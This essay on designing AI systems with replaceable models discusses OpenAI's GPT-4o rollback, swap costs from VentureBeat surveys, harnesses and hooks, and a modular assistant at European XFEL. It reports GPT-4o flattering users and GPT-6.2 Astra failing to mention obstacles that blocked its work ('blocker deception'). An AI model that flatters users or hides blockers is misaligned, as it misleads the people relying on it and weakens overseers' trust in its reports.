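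The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This change removed much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The repair gives some support to both designs. The quickest remedy was to edit a separate piece of text. The complete remedy relied on the model being a single unit with a known earlier version, which OpenAI could restore without finding out which change was responsible. But OpenAI had to withdraw the whole update, presumably including any improvements from the newer data. In Clark and Baldwin's terms, it had one option on the entire update instead of an option on each change.

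The cause remains uncertain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention a combination of changes. The longer account says only that each change "may have played a part". To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes, and it has published no such comparison. The three changes it names would give eight versions, including one with none of them.

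Separate models might not have prevented the problem, because a model that only gave personal advice could have become just as flattering if OpenAI had trained it on the same ratings. But the flattery would have been less likely to spread to unrelated work, such as reviewing a user's code.

### Mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra

Developers now test for far more kinds of misbehaviour, but an update can still reduce one kind and increase another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses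 this as "blocker deception".

This kind of fault is troublesome in a system with replaceable parts because it hides the failure of another component. If the shop's assistant cannot open the refund policy and answers from memory without reporting the problem, staff may not find out, and the shop may go on quoting an old policy for weeks.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. It thus addressed the fault without changing the model's weights, as it had at first with GPT-4o. A customer who runs the model in different software would presumably have to write and test similar instructions.

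By OpenAI's figures, the new Astra also scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged most user feedback to be negative and wrote that the model solves very hard problems but struggles to understand what people want from it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. Customers can stay with an older version or move to the new one, but they cannot get the new version's lower price and greater ability without its changes in behavior.

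Outsiders can see that these traits changed together but cannot tell whether one caused the other. The obstacle problem could be a side effect of training for some other ability, or a separate fault that a specialised model would also have had.

### What it costs customers to replace a model

Companies that build on someone else's model treat it as one part of a larger system, and often buy software that makes the model easy to replace. This software, called a "gateway", sits between their applications and the model suppliers, so an engineer can switch models by changing one line of code. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat called a model relatively easy to swap, "at least in theory".

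VentureBeat's own survey in October suggested that practice is different (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). VentureBeat asked people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of all respondents, 47 per cent said yes. Those who said yes described the extra engineering work as follows.

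| Result of the swap | Share of those who had swapped |
|---|---|
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| Took a few weeks or more | 70% |
| Took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| New model did as well or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

These percentages may rest on few people. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June survey on the same subject had 101 respondents, who chose to take part, and advises readers to treat some findings as directional. If the October sample was about the same size, roughly 47 people had been through a swap. The 70 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the 13 per cent would represent six people. The respondents also gave estimates from memory, not from records of hours worked.

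Even with those margins, easy swaps seem to be the exception. The survey supports the modular design in one respect, because the companies did replace the model and keep the rest of the application, and just over half got results at least as good as before. But it also shows how little the formal interface covers. A gateway ensures that text goes in and comes out, but the application also depends on how the model interprets vague instructions, when it calls a tool, and how often it stops to ask a question. Parnas wanted a module to hide the decisions that were likely to change, but a model's behavior changes with each version, and engineers write prompts that depend on it.

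OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 describes changes to both the formal interface and the model's behaviour. The interface changes are tedious but easy to list. Developers have to remove certain settings from their requests and send tool calls through a newer channel. The changes in behaviour need more judgement. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made an assumption. It is also better at following instructions, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking every instruction file the model can read.

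Improving the model can therefore break an application. Suppose one of the shop's old files contains a rule that the assistant must consult a manager before any refund, which staff abandoned years ago. The previous model tended to overlook the file, so refunds went through. The new model follows it, and customers have to wait. The fault was in the file, but nobody noticed it until the shop changed the model.

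A harness is the code that gives a model its instructions and controls its tools. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the storage company Box, told VentureBeat that the harness now affects results more than the choice among the best models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination. Four harnesses and five models, for example, would make 20 pairs to test instead of nine separate parts.

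Fine-tuning ties a company more closely to one model. While developing a shopping assistant, PayPal moved to a smaller model and fine-tuned it, which improved accuracy but not enough. It later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had the same complaint. Both cases suggest that a specialised model is not easy to replace, at least when a company makes it by adapting someone else's model.

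Other data suggest that switching is common. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a six-week half-life for AI models, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Most of the AI traffic Vercel measured went to models less than two months old. This does not necessarily contradict the survey, because new applications can start on the latest model without replacing anything, and traffic figures give more weight to heavy users, who have more to gain from switching.

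For example, if a swap takes five weeks of an engineer's time at $3,000 a week, it costs $15,000. If the new model is 20 per cent cheaper, a company that spends $10,000 a month on its model saves $2,000 a month and recovers the cost of the swap in seven and a half months, by which time several newer models may be available. A company that spends $100,000 a month recovers it in about three weeks. The smaller company may therefore do better to skip some releases, while the larger one has reason to adopt nearly all of them.

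The survey did not cover which parts of the application needed work, why companies swapped models, or whether they had a gateway. It also has no comparison with ordinary software, where replacing a database can take months too. A company with one model behind ten applications may have to test all ten after a swap, much as Segment had to test every service that used its shared libraries. With separate models, the company could make those changes at different times, but none of them would be easier.

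Some of this work may come to take less effort. According to OpenAI's guide, Codex can apply the recommended changes to a project automatically. Someone still has to decide afterwards whether the application's answers are good enough, which requires tests the company wrote for its own purposes.

### Designing for replacement at European XFEL

*From Overload to Insights* describes an assistant at the X-ray laser facility European XFEL whose developers planned from the start for its parts to be replaced. They expected AI tools to keep changing, so they made "minimal effort to replace components" one of their 21 requirements. They divided the system into an agent program, a connection to the facility's computing cluster, connections to sources of documentation, and a reporting function that sends conversations to staff. They then chose existing free software for each part and connected the parts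 mostly through a common standard.

A shared standard gave the team more parts to choose from, but some did not work with the facility's existing systems. One promising connection to the cluster needed software that was incompatible with the cluster's configuration. The official connector for the facility's code server required settings that ordinary users could not change, so the team used a third-party connector.

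The language model was the least predictable part. Thirteen staff tried the second prototype in April 2026, and the team kept adjusting a file of plain-language instructions when the agent misbehaved. The effect of the instructions varied with the model, the amount of reasoning and the wording. Small models sometimes failed to reuse the facility's own code libraries. The team concluded that important steps should not depend on instructions alone. It recommends "hooks", pieces of ordinary code that run automatically at fixed points, for example to ensure that a required step happens whichever model is in use.

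A hook makes changing models safer because it does not depend on the model's behavior. If the shop's payment software itself refuses refunds after fourteen days, a new model that misreads the policy can give a customer the wrong answer, but it can't issue a late refund. The team kept plain-language instructions for rules that are easier to express in prose, and it would need to recheck those instructions after each change of model.

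The team judged the second prototype easier to maintain than the first, but had tested it only in one-hour sessions with individual staff members. It has not yet tried the system in long-term use or with visiting scientists. The agent program the team chose in March 2026 did not yet support hooks, although two competing programs did. Adding hooks might soon give the team a reason to replace the agent program and find out how much work it takes to replace a major part of the system.
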